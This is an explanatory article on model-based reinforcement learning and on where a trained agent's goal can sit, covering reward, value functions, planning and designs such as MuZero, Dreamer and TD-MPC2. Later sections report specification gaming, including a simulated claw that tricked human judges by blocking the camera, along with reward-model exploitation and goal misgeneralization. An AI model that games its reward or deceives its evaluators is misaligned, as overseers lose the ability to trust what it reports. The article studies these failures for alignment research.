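# Model-based reinforcement learning and the control of an AI agent's learned goals

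## What model-based reinforcement learning is and where a goal can sit in it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers call the program an agent and refer to everything it acts on as the environment. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will cause, and it can use those predictions to compare courses of action before taking one. The best-known examples play board games. Some researchers think the human brain works similarly, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, may also work this way.

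Model-based reinforcement learning matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because it appears to separate an agent's knowledge from its goals. One part of the agent predicts what will happen, and another rates it as good or bad. If the two are separate, someone could choose what the agent pursues without changing what it knows. Whether they are separate in a capable agent is disputed.

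### The loop

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the position of the pieces on a board, and picks an action. The environment changes, and the agent gets a new observation and a number called the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. A programmer usually writes it, and it can be as short as one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw. Diagrams differ on where to put the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey (Murphy, 2024), has the environment send the reward in the standard formal model, but also includes a diagram of an agent that works out its own reward by comparing its state with a goal. In both cases the reward function is outside the parts that learn.

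Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The usual total is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor can also represent an assumption that everything might stop at the next step with probability 1 − γ. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and γ is 0.95, the agent in effect looks about two seconds ahead. Choosing the discount factor is therefore already a choice about goals, because an agent with a two-second horizon has almost no reason to start anything whose reward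 is an hour away.

An agent's policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action. The value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a situation if it keeps following its policy. People often confuse reward and value. A commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, used a playground slide to explain the difference. If an agent earns reward for being high up, its reward near the top of the slide is high but its value is low, because it will soon be at the bottom.

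Reward and value do have a fixed relation, which goes by the name of Bellman's equation. The value of a situation equals the reward now plus γ times the value of whatever situation comes next, averaged over the things that might happen:

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

The letter s stands for the present situation, a for the action the policy picks there, s′ for the next situation and E for the average. A perfect value function would satisfy this equation in every situation. Real agents learn an approximation from experience.

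### Habit and map

One commuter turns left at the bakery every morning because that has always got her to work on time. She doesn't know where the other streets lead. When the council closes the road, she keeps turning left until she has been late often enough to lose the habit. Another commuter has a map. When he hears about the closure, he crosses out the road and plans another route before leaving home. If both their offices move across town, he can still use his map, but her habit will no longer get her to work.

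*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, first divides reinforcement learning methods into model-free and model-based. Some model-free methods estimate how good each action is and take the best one, while others adjust the policy directly. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic, which rates what the actor does. Model-based methods use a world model, which predicts what will happen next given an action. The agent may learn this model from data or be given it, as with the rules of chess. Planning is using the world model to compare imagined courses of action.

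Engineers mostly like world models because they reduce the real-world experience an agent needs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose joints wear out as it practises. Practising inside a world model uses only computing time. The second half of the commuter story, where the destination changes but the map stays the same, shows why world models matter for alignment.

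Most working systems combine habits with planning from a model, and a goal can move from one to the other. In the discussion under his post, Byrnes described putting on his shoes because he pictures himself at home ten minutes later, eating candy from the shop. After many such trips, putting on the shoes, which began as the first step of a plan, feels worthwhile even when he doesn't picture the candy.

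*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classical form of model-based learning in which the model has two components, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. The model in this classical sense therefore includes part of the agent's objective. It is clearer to call the first component the world model and the second the reward model.

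### From Dyna to the alignment debate

Richard Sutton's Dyna is the early landmark. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) showed a system that learned a navigation task by trial and error, built a model of its surroundings, and planned routes with the model while still improving it. The follow-up, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991), allowed for models that are often wrong and had the system store the results of planning as quick reactions.

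DeepMind's AlphaZero combined planning with deep neural networks. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game, so its world model was perfect from the start. By playing itself, it learned to predict which moves were promising and how well a position was likely to turn out, and it used both predictions to guide a search through possible continuations. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and did not lose any of their 100 games. Two years later, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced MuZero, which learned its own model instead of being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

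In a March 2021 post, Byrnes assumed that AGI would belong to this family of designs, with a learned world model, a learned value function, a learned planner, and a hand-written reward function that trains the value function. He asked what would go wrong. His series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" followed in early 2022, and he announced a substantial revision of it in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). There he describes the human brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. He argues that programmers who build it will find a "reward function slot" in their source code, and that no one knows what to put in it.

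Today's leading AI systems are large language models, not model-based reinforcement learning agents. They learn first by predicting text. Reinforcement learning then trains them to suit human preferences and to solve problems with checkable answers, but van Duijn and colleagues class this training as model-free. Byrnes treats language models as a different class of algorithm and says they are off-topic for his series. How much of a planner's structure language-model agents share is a separate question, and the proposals for controlling a planner's goals apply to them only to the extent that they share it.

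### Six places for a goal

Much of the field treats a goal as a reward to maximize. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. That caveat is important for a trained agent, because its "goal" could refer to several different things.

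A company wants its delivery robot to bring parcels to the people who ordered them. A programmer writes a rule that gives the robot one point whenever a scanner at the door reads a barcode. After training, one could locate the robot's goal in at least six places.

| Place | In the robot | What controlling the goal there would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | Customers have their parcels | Deciding what one wants, clearly enough for someone to build it |
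| The reward function | One point per scan | Rewriting the rule and relying on training to carry the change into the learned parts |
| The reward model | A learned prediction of whether an imagined move ends in a scan | Replacing or retraining the predictor, so that imagined outcomes score differently |
| The value function | A learned estimate of the scans to come from here | Changing the estimates directly, for instance by attaching a high value to a chosen idea |
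| The policy | A learned tendency to head for front doors | Training or restricting the actions themselves, with the goal left implicit |
| A concept in the world model | The robot's internal representation of "the customer has the parcel" | Finding that representation and making the agent rate plans by it |

The robot rates its plans with its reward model, its value function or both. Whatever it uses to rate them is its learned objective, which most proposals aim to control. This objective can differ from what the company wants because the reward rule was poorly specified, in which case the robot may collect points by waving one parcel at the scanner all day (specification gaming). Or the rule may be fine, but the learned parts may give high ratings to something that only coincided with reward during training (goal misgeneralization).

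The last row of the table needs explaining, because a concept is not a goal until something gives it value. In Byrnes's example, a person can like football only because "football" is a concept in their world model. A pattern of sensations they have never conceived of might turn out to be rewarding, but they can't like it in advance or plan to bring it about. A person can also like the idea that the universe is infinite, though no ordinary reward function could take that idea as input. The value function takes the world model's internal variables as input, while the reward function takes whatever the programmer connected to it, such as a button, a score or a camera feed.

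Byrnes first concluded from this that the value function and the reward function are bound to be misaligned. The commenter with the slide objected that nobody wants them to be equal, and that a value function is correct when it solves Bellman's equation for the given reward function and world model. Byrnes agreed to distinguish a predictor of reward from a predictor of summed reward, which is why the two have separate rows in the table. The commenter preferred an agent that consults the actual reward function rather than a learned substitute, though he granted that writing one by hand is "also asking for trouble".

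The policy is easy to overlook as a place where a planning agent's goal can sit. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search at Atari games to a single simulation, so that it chose actions from its policy alone, and it still played well. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. If so, replacing such an agent's learned objective would leave in place a competent policy still suited to the old objective, at least until further training changed it.

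### How separate the parts are

The central hope is that an agent's knowledge and its objective are separate enough for someone to set the objective without damaging the knowledge. This rests on the sound intuition that skill at prediction does not give an agent a goal. Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, the program would make random moves forever. Its goals come from the reward function, which the programmer controls.

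MuZero, however, is an awkward example for the hope of separating knowledge from goals. Its designers trained all its parts jointly to predict reward, value and the moves that search would recommend. Nothing required its internal states to describe the board. Because what MuZero learns depends on its reward, a reward of zero everywhere would leave it with no goal and almost no training signal for learning how the game works. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that a model trained separately from the planner cannot adapt to the needs of planning and that its errors may compound. Cleanly separating knowledge from goals may therefore reduce performance. A world model trained to predict observations is a better candidate for this separation, because observations provide a training signal regardless of the reward.

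Recent mathematical work blurs the line from the other side. A model-free agent's value estimates look like pure evaluation. In a maze with one rewarding exit, the best achievable value of a square is γ raised to the power of its distance from the exit, so two squares at equal distance get the same number and the values alone cannot tell them apart. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, proved that this ambiguity disappears when an agent has learned values for enough different goals. For a given situation and action, each goal supplies one equation:

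Q(goal) = Σ P(s′) · [r(s′, goal) + γV(s′, goal)]

Q is the agent's estimate of the value of that action for that goal. The sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and P(s′) is the unknown probability of each. Many sets of probabilities may fit a single goal, but only one set fits when there are as many independent goals as situations. Anyone who knows the reward functions and the agent's value estimates can then solve for that set. When the outcome of each action is certain and the number of situations is finite, one goal is usually enough.

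Letcher and colleagues tested the method on small standard problems. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the agents had trained on only four goals, all about position. The researchers extracted a world model from the agents' value estimates and trained new policies entirely inside it. Those policies were close to optimal at goals about angular velocity, which the original agents had never pursued. In MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, agents trained on position and agents trained on velocity contained nearly the same model.

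This is mixed news for the central hope. Agents with quite different goals can share the same knowledge, and someone can extract that knowledge and use it for something new. But the knowledge was stored in the value estimates, so overwriting such estimates to change what an agent pursues could well erase some of what it knows, unless a separate world model holds a copy. The environments were also small, with a handful of variables, and the agents in them were far simpler than one that has concepts like "customer".

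The central worry would remain even if the division were perfect, because both the knowledge and the objective are learned and neither is labeled. A programmer can read the reward function, but the learned parts are large arrays of numbers, and MuZero's internal states have no assigned meaning at all. To make a robot care about customers having their parcels, someone must first find which numbers represent that. Byrnes calls the learned knowledge a "giant unlabeled world-model" and doubts that inspection alone will solve the problem. People might be able to understand any single entry, he writes, but there would be millions of them, some would be hard to describe, and the agent would keep changing them as it learned. Developers who kept pausing their agent to check would risk falling behind a less careful firm that didn't pause.

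## How the agent scores plans, and how planning exploits errors

A planning agent has to reduce each course of action it imagines to one number, or it cannot compare them. It also has to stop imagining somewhere. So it looks a few steps ahead, adds up the rewards that its reward model predicts along the way, and lets the value function stand in for everything that comes later. The score of a plan of n steps is:

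score = Σ γᵏ r̂ₖ + γⁿ V(ŝₙ), with k running from 0 to n − 1

Each r̂ₖ is a predicted reward, ŝₙ is the situation that the world model predicts at the end of the plan, and V is the value function. The agent scores plans using only learned estimates, not the reward function itself.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent looks two steps ahead.

| Plan | Predicted rewards | Value of the end state | Calculation | Score |
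|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 | 3.52 |
| B | 0, then 0 | 5 | 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 | 4.05 |
| B, with its end value lowered | 0, then 0 | 4 | 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 | 3.24 |

The agent chooses plan B at first because B leads to a state that the value function rates highly. If someone lowers that rating from 5 to 4, the agent chooses plan A instead, even though its knowledge of the world hasn't changed. The choice switches once the rating drops below about 4.35, so an estimation error of 0.7 can redirect the agent just as a deliberate edit can.

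How much each part contributes depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent earns a steady reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so its return is 100. If it looks three steps ahead, the predicted rewards supply about 3 of those points and the value function supplies the other 97. Replacing only this agent's reward model would therefore change very little. The two parts would contribute equally only if the agent looked about 69 steps ahead.

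### What each design consults when it acts

MuZero builds a tree of possible futures before every move. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the present position. In Atari games, this network takes the last 32 screen images and the accompanying actions. A second network takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A third takes any hidden state and outputs a value and a policy, which here is a set of probabilities over the possible moves.

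The search repeats a short cycle that Schrittwieser and colleagues call a simulation. Starting from the present position, the agent follows the tree down to a move it has not yet tried and gets the networks' predictions there. It then carries the resulting score back up the path and updates the average of every move along it. At each fork it takes the move with the highest total of:

average score + c × prior × √(all visits at this fork) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

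The prior is the probability that the policy gave the move, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the agent has tried move X nine times, with an average score of 0.6, and move Y seven times, with an average of 0.5. The policy gave X a prior of 0.2 and Y a prior of 0.6. X comes to 0.70 and Y to 0.88, so the search tries Y next despite its lower average. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, the agent chooses a move to play, and it is more likely to choose moves that the search visited more often. The choice therefore depends on the world model, the reward model, the value function and the policy. Because the policy sets the priors, the agent's old habits influence which futures it examines.

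MuZero reached a median score of 2,041% on the Atari games, where 100% is a human tester's score. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, scored 1,921% with nearly twice as much play.

A search tree suits games in which the agent picks from a short list of moves. A robot's joints can turn by any amount, so *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) uses trajectory optimization. The agent draws many random sequences of actions, runs each one through its world model, and scores it with the formula above. It then draws new sequences closer to those that scored best, and repeats. After a few rounds it carries out only the first action, observes the result, and plans again. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings of BMPC, a 2025 refinement of the design: 512 candidate sequences of three steps each, 24 of them suggested by the policy, over at least six rounds.

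The policy has a smaller role here than in MuZero. It suggests some of the candidates and supplies the action at the end of each rollout, but the agent chooses among candidates using the predicted rewards and the end value. Editing those estimates should therefore change the agent's behaviour immediately.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for every task, and it outperformed earlier methods in all four task families. They also trained single agents on 80 tasks together. The average score, out of 100, rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. A 2026 successor called Newt trains one world model across hundreds of tasks, with each task specified in language, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

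Dreamer does its planning in advance. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Dreamer family of agents as having a world model, a critic and an actor, with the world model generating imaginary experience that the critic and actor learn from. When the agent acts for real, it processes its observations with the world model and picks an action with the actor, without imagining futures or scoring plans.

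The newest major version is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. The training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the video, given the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The researchers added a policy, which learned to imitate what players did in each of 20 tasks, and a reward model, which learned to predict when a task's reward arrives.
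3. The policy practised in imagined play. The reward model labeled each imagined moment, and a value function estimated what would follow. Training made an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function had predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.

The target in the third phase is a blend of plan scores computed over different lengths. So Dreamer learns from the sum that MuZero uses to choose a move.

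Dreamer 4 trained without playing the real game. The researchers then tested it in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Finding a diamond takes an experienced human about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it by learning from recordings alone. The best rival in the comparison, built on Google's Gemma 3 model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. But Murphy's survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Dreamer 4's larger world model is slower to sample from. Much research still uses the smaller DreamerV3. The November 2026 work on memory, for example, uses it along with two related models with different network designs.

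These differences matter when trying to change what an agent pursues. Lowering a value can change TD-MPC2's very next action, but it doesn't change Dreamer's behaviour until the actor has trained again, and that training can fail. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) tested DreamerV3 agents that had learned four tasks in turn and forgotten one of them. The researchers froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined experience of the forgotten task. With Dreamer's standard reinforcement learning, none of three runs recovered the skill in 20,000 updates, and performance in one fell to zero. When the actor instead learned to imitate its own imagined attempts after they had been graded, all three runs recovered the skill within 7,500 updates. Three runs is a small sample, but the agent had once mastered this task and the world model's knowledge of it was intact,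 so training the actor to pursue a new objective might be even harder.

### What the world model learns to predict

All three designs have a world model, but they train it on different targets. MuZero's model learns only the quantities that its search uses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a value-equivalent model, meaning that a sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in reality, whatever the hidden states in between look like. Dreamer's model also has to reproduce what the agent observes. In Dreamer 4, the part that compresses the video learns by reconstructing frames that have had random patches blanked out. TD-MPC2 falls between the two because its model predicts its own encoding of the next observation but never has to turn that encoding back into an observation.

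The delivery robot earns one point for scanning a parcel, whether the customer then takes it or the robot drops it in a hedge. If nothing later depends on where the parcel ended up, a value-equivalent model doesn't need to distinguish these two futures. Someone who wants the robot to care whether the customer has the parcel may then find nothing in the model's hidden states to attach a value to. A model that must predict the camera image, however, has to distinguish a parcel in a hedge from one in the customer's hands.

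That makes Dreamer's world model a better place to look for human concepts, but they may not be there. Reconstruction trains the model to get the pixels right, and a customer's consent or disappointment may barely show in the pixels. The network also doesn't have to store "parcel" in one place. Dreamer 4's imagined worlds stay consistent over a context of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change. Still, human players could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, inside the imagined game, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model.

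Hansen and colleagues leave reconstruction out because, they argue, predicting raw images far into the future is difficult and doesn't necessarily improve control. This creates a conflict between performance and inspection, since the model that takes the least compute to plan with may also be the one in which a human can recognize the least.

The training target also affects how cleanly knowledge can be separated from goals. Hafner and colleagues built Dreamer 4 so that information about the current task reaches the policy and the reward model but not the video predictions. Only actions can directly change those predictions. Otherwise, a network given the task "find a diamond" might learn to predict diamonds because of the task rather than the agent's actions. Most of the knowledge also came from video alone. A version trained with actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video reached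 85% of the full version's accuracy on one standard measure of image quality and matched it on another.

TD-MPC2's multitask agents have no such barrier, because a learned code for the task feeds into all five of the agent's networks, including the one that predicts what happens next. When Hansen and colleagues plotted these codes, tasks with similar bodies and objects lay close together, and similar objectives mattered less. The codes therefore hold a good deal of information about the tasks' dynamics as well as their goals.

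MuZero-style training also blurs the boundary. The reward model and value function learn from imagined states, even when those states are wrong, but their targets come from what actually happened. Evers and colleagues point out that these parts therefore learn to compensate for large errors in the world model. A value function taken from elsewhere would lack those corrections, so even if it valued real states ideally, it could assign the wrong values to the states this world model produces.

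In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate MuZero's model is. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave. Predictions one or two steps ahead were close to perfect. The errors grew with every further step, even for the agent's usual behaviour, and were larger for sequences the agent would rarely choose.

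In a second experiment, He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance, so the search treated all moves as equally promising. They also replaced the value function with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. The search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They conclude that the policy saves time by pointing the search at good moves and also keeps it in the region where the model is accurate.

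This is a problem for giving such an agent a new goal and letting it plan. MuZero's model is accurate mainly for the kinds of actions it already takes, and a new goal would require others. These results come from three small games without chance events, so they support only limited conclusions. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's search kept pace with a search using the true rules even at 10 seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. But the policy still guided that search, and the goal was the same.

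### Why the winning plan is usually overrated

An agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimated value tends to choose one it has overestimated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan picked at random has an expected error of 0, but the highest estimate among 10 plans averages about 1.5, all of it error. Among 1,000 plans, it averages about 3.2. Searching more plans increases the overestimate because it gives the agent more chances to find a large error.

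Searching still helps, because plans usually differ in true value. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 on average but is worth about 2.3. That is much better than a random plan, but half what the agent expects. This assumes the errors have no extreme outliers. If errors give a few plans in a million absurdly high estimates, a powerful enough search will find those plans, and their true value may be no better than average.

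Overrating every plan equally doesn't change the agent's choice. In the earlier example, adding 10 to both end values leaves plan B ahead by the same margin. Overrating does harm when the errors are uneven, especially when they are largest in unfamiliar situations, as He and colleagues found MuZero's to be.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the overrating in TD-MPC2 by comparing the value function's estimates with the return that the agent's policy earned over 100 real episodes. The estimates were off by 15% on a simple task with a hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog with 36 controls, and 746% and 2,159% on two tasks with a humanoid that has 61 controls. These errors remained even though TD-MPC2 guards against overrating by keeping five value networks and training them towards the lower estimate of two picked at random.

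Lin and colleagues argue that planning can keep an agent from correcting such mistakes, which it would normally do by trying the overrated plan, getting less reward than expected, and lowering its estimate. They give a toy example with six situations, two of which end the episode. The value function overrates one of the endings. When the agent starts on the left, looking one step ahead always takes it to the good ending, so it never visits the overrated one and never corrects the error. When it later starts on the right, it chooses badly because of that error. An agent without lookahead would have gone to the overrated ending and corrected its estimate. In TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the actions and so determines what data the agent collects, while the value function estimates what the policy would achieve. The agent may therefore rarely visit the situations where the policy would go wrong.

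Evers and colleagues describe a worse version of the same problem. Some agents plan again from stored situations to give the policy fresh examples to imitate. They never carry out those plans, so an error that made one look good may never be tested against real outcomes.

Planning can also correct errors in the value function. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports on a TD-MPC2 agent that was trained without its planner to make a simulated dog run. Its value function badly underrated good actions and gave almost the same estimate for every episode, apparently because the agent had never encountered anything better. *Dream-MPC* concludes that the planner's random sampling partly corrects the value function by taking the agent to states that the policy alone would miss. The net effect of planning on the value function therefore depends on whether the agent gets to try out what it imagines.

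A planner can also exploit errors in the world model. A plan can score well because the model wrongly predicts, for example, that a robot will keep its balance or that a wall isn't there. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this "model exploitation" and warns that in Dreamer the errors can accumulate over an imagined rollout. Evers and colleagues provide indirect evidence. If a planner exploits the mistakes of one model, averaging each plan's scores over several models should help, because a plan then has to score well in all of them. Adding a second model to BMPC improved performance over the course of training by 10%, while four models improved it by 22% and eight by 33%. These gains are consistent with model exploitation, although averaging would also help with ordinary noise.

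Reward models can also err, and an agent training in imagination receives no true reward to correct them. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies this way. For each task, a small network learns from demonstrations to classify imagined states as successful or not, and the policy earns one point for every imagined step classified as successful. A policy that found a state the network misclassified as successful could stay there and collect a point at each step. With a second world model, called A2World, the researchers didn't train a reward model because they judged the world model too inaccurate to optimize a policy inside it. Hafner and colleagues also took precautions with Dreamer 4. Half of its training data consisted of clips in which the player completed a task, and they didn't train the video predictions on those clips because the model would then predict success too often.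 Both teams evidently expected trouble but didn't measure it here, and the evidence on value functions is much firmer.

Some agents first generate a target, meaning a desirable situation, and then look for a way to reach it, instead of working forward step by step. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most agents of this kind trust whatever targets they generate, including ones they cannot reach. He calls the resulting behaviour delusional. A target may be permanently impossible, such as a delivery robot standing inside a wall, or impossible from the agent's current situation, such as the robot still holding a parcel that it has handed over and cannot get back. A value function may rate such targets highly, and its ratings don't reflect whether the agent can reach them. Zhao adds a separate learned evaluator that estimates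 whether a target is feasible, so that the agent can reject infeasible ones. He reports significantly better performance in several kinds of planning agent.

### What the remedies cost

Looking only a few steps ahead leaves less room for errors in the world model, but it makes the agent rely more on the value function, which has errors of its own. With γ at 0.9, the end value counts for 81% of its full size in the score after two steps and 12% after twenty. Evers and colleagues compromise by looking six steps ahead instead of three and averaging the scores that the plan would get if it stopped after one step, two steps and so on. This lowers the score of a plan that looks good only because of its final state, whether or not the agent would really reach that state.

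Another option is to keep the agent close to what it has done before. In MuZero the policy does this as a side effect. Lin and colleagues do it on purpose by training the policy to stay near the actions that the planner has already taken, which improved results considerably on the humanoid tasks. They restrained the policy because they believe restraining the planner inevitably harms exploration. Dreamer 4's third phase has a similar restraint, a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation of human players.

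The most direct remedy is to charge plans for uncertainty. The agent keeps several models or value functions that started from different random settings. They tend to agree about familiar situations and to disagree about strange ones, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of doubt:

cautious score = average score − β × disagreement

If the agent comparing plans A and B has four value functions, they might give 8, 7, 3 and 2 for the end of plan B. The average is still 5, but the standard deviation is about 2.5, which gives the plan's score a spread of about 2.1. With β at 0.5, subtracting half of that spread lowers B's score from 4.05 to about 3.0. The four functions give nearly equal values for plan A, so its score stays near 3.5 and the agent chooses A.

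The agent can't tell from the numbers whether that is the right choice. Plan B may look good only because the model is wrong, or it may be an excellent idea that the agent has never tried. A penalty for uncertainty is largely a penalty for novelty. Evers and colleagues applied such a penalty to the plans that the policy learns to imitate. It helped on tasks where a mistake, such as a fall, can end the episode early. On tasks without early endings, it brought no benefit and sometimes did harm, so they switched it off there. On a humanoid walking task, raising β to 10 improved results, but raising it further to 30 lost some of that improvement.

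This kind of caution has little downside for a robot that might fall over, but it is a bigger drawback for an agent meant to find something new, such as a drug or a proof, because its best plans are likely to be unfamiliar. Developers who want inventive agents will be tempted to turn β down.

Disagreement between the estimates also doesn't reveal errors that they all share. If four value functions are trained on barcode scans, all four will give a high score to a plan of waving one parcel at the scanner all day, and the disagreement penalty will barely lower that score.

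## How reward trains the value function, and why the learned goal can differ

Value functions that learned from the same rewards can share the same mistakes. The standard way for them to learn is temporal-difference learning. Each time the agent moves from one situation to the next, it adjusts its estimate for the situation it has just left:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the old estimate, r is the reward the agent received on the way, and V(s′) is its estimate for the situation it has reached, which the discount factor γ shrinks a little. The sum r + γV(s′) is a second estimate of the same quantity, usually a slightly better one because it includes a real reward. The bracket is the difference between the two estimates, called the temporal-difference error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent corrects at once. When the errors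 average zero in every situation, the value function satisfies Bellman's equation.

Suppose an agent walks from square A to square B and then to an exit that gives a reward of 10. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.25, and let every value estimate start at 0. On the first walk, B's estimate rises to 2.5, but A's stays at 0 because the step to B gave no reward and B's estimate was still 0. On the second walk, A's estimate rises to about 0.6 and B's to about 4.4. After many walks, B's estimate settles at 10 and A's at 9. Value spreads backwards from the reward to what regularly precedes it, which is how putting on one's shoes can come to feel worthwhile without any thought of candy.

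Reward shouldn't train every part of an agent in this way. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines Ned, whose brain reacts to a bad event by changing all its connections to make that event less likely. On a camping trip, a scuttling noise wakes Ned, and he looks up to find an enormous spider coming at him. Afterwards he finds camping less appealing, which is useful, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to recognize a spider. Byrnes argues that the parts of a brain that perceive and predict need a different training signal from the parts that choose. MuZero's world model also learns from rewards, but it avoids Ned's problem because it is trained to predict bad rewards as accurately as good ones.

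### A coin beside a wall

A value function can't store a separate number for every situation in a complicated world, so it calculates its estimates from features of the situation. This lets it rate situations it has never seen, but it may assign value to the wrong feature.

In an example game, a coin always lies beside a wall, and reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. The agent's value function has one weight for each of two features, "coin" and "wall", and its estimate is the sum of the weights for the features present. Both weights start at 0. After each visit to the coin, the agent calculates the error, which is the reward minus the estimate, and adds 0.25 times that error to the weight of every feature present.

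| Visit | Estimate before | Error | Coin weight after | Wall weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.375 | 4.375 |
| After many | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The estimate ends up exactly right, so training stops changing the weights. Any two weights that add up to 10 would have fitted the rewards equally well, including 10 for the wall and 0 for the coin, so the rewards don't determine whether the agent values the coin or the wall. If the designer now puts a coin in the open and leaves a bare wall elsewhere, this agent rates each of them at 5.

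The split depends on details the designer may never have considered. If earlier training had left the wall's weight at 4, the weights would end at 3 for the coin and 7 for the wall. If it had left the wall's weight at 10, the error would be zero from the start and the coin would never gain any value. The split also changes if the wall fills more of the screen and its feature counts as 2 instead of 1. The wall then supplies 8 of the 10 points and the coin only 2.

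If the agent also gets a reward of 10 for coins in the open and no reward for bare walls, the only weights that fit are 10 for the coin and 0 for the wall. But to provide this experience, the designer has to know which features to separate, and a real environment contains far more than two.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

The reward function in the coin game correctly captured the designer's aim, because it rewarded the agent for getting the coin. An agent that later heads for a bare wall shows goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the reward only in training.

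*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case of specification gaming from 2017. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that the claw appeared to be holding it, and the human judges rewarded the agent.

An agent that games its specification earns high reward while doing the wrong thing, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal earns low reward once the situation changes. A better reward function would have helped in the claw example, but in the coin example it would have helped only if the training situations had changed too. Byrnes makes a similar distinction in *The technical alignment problem*, a post in his brain-like-AGI series. He uses "outer alignment" for a reward function that matches what the designer wants, and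 "inner alignment" for a value function whose rating of an imagined plan matches the reward the plan would actually trigger.

### Correction comes after the act

A planning agent rates a plan before carrying it out, but the reward that could correct the rating arrives only afterwards. The delay is harmless when mistakes are minor. Byrnes describes a woman who has always liked jazz but is now depressed. Her value function still rates jazz highly, so she puts some on, but she doesn't enjoy it and turns it off. She may not try again for a long time.

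The delay matters more when an act is hard to reverse. With a learning rate of 0.25, an agent that overrates an act by 8 points still overrates it by 6 after one attempt and by 0.8 after eight. Eight attempts do little harm if the act is taking a slow road. If the act is releasing a chemical into a river or deleting the only copy of a file, the first attempt does most of the damage, before the agent has corrected its estimate.

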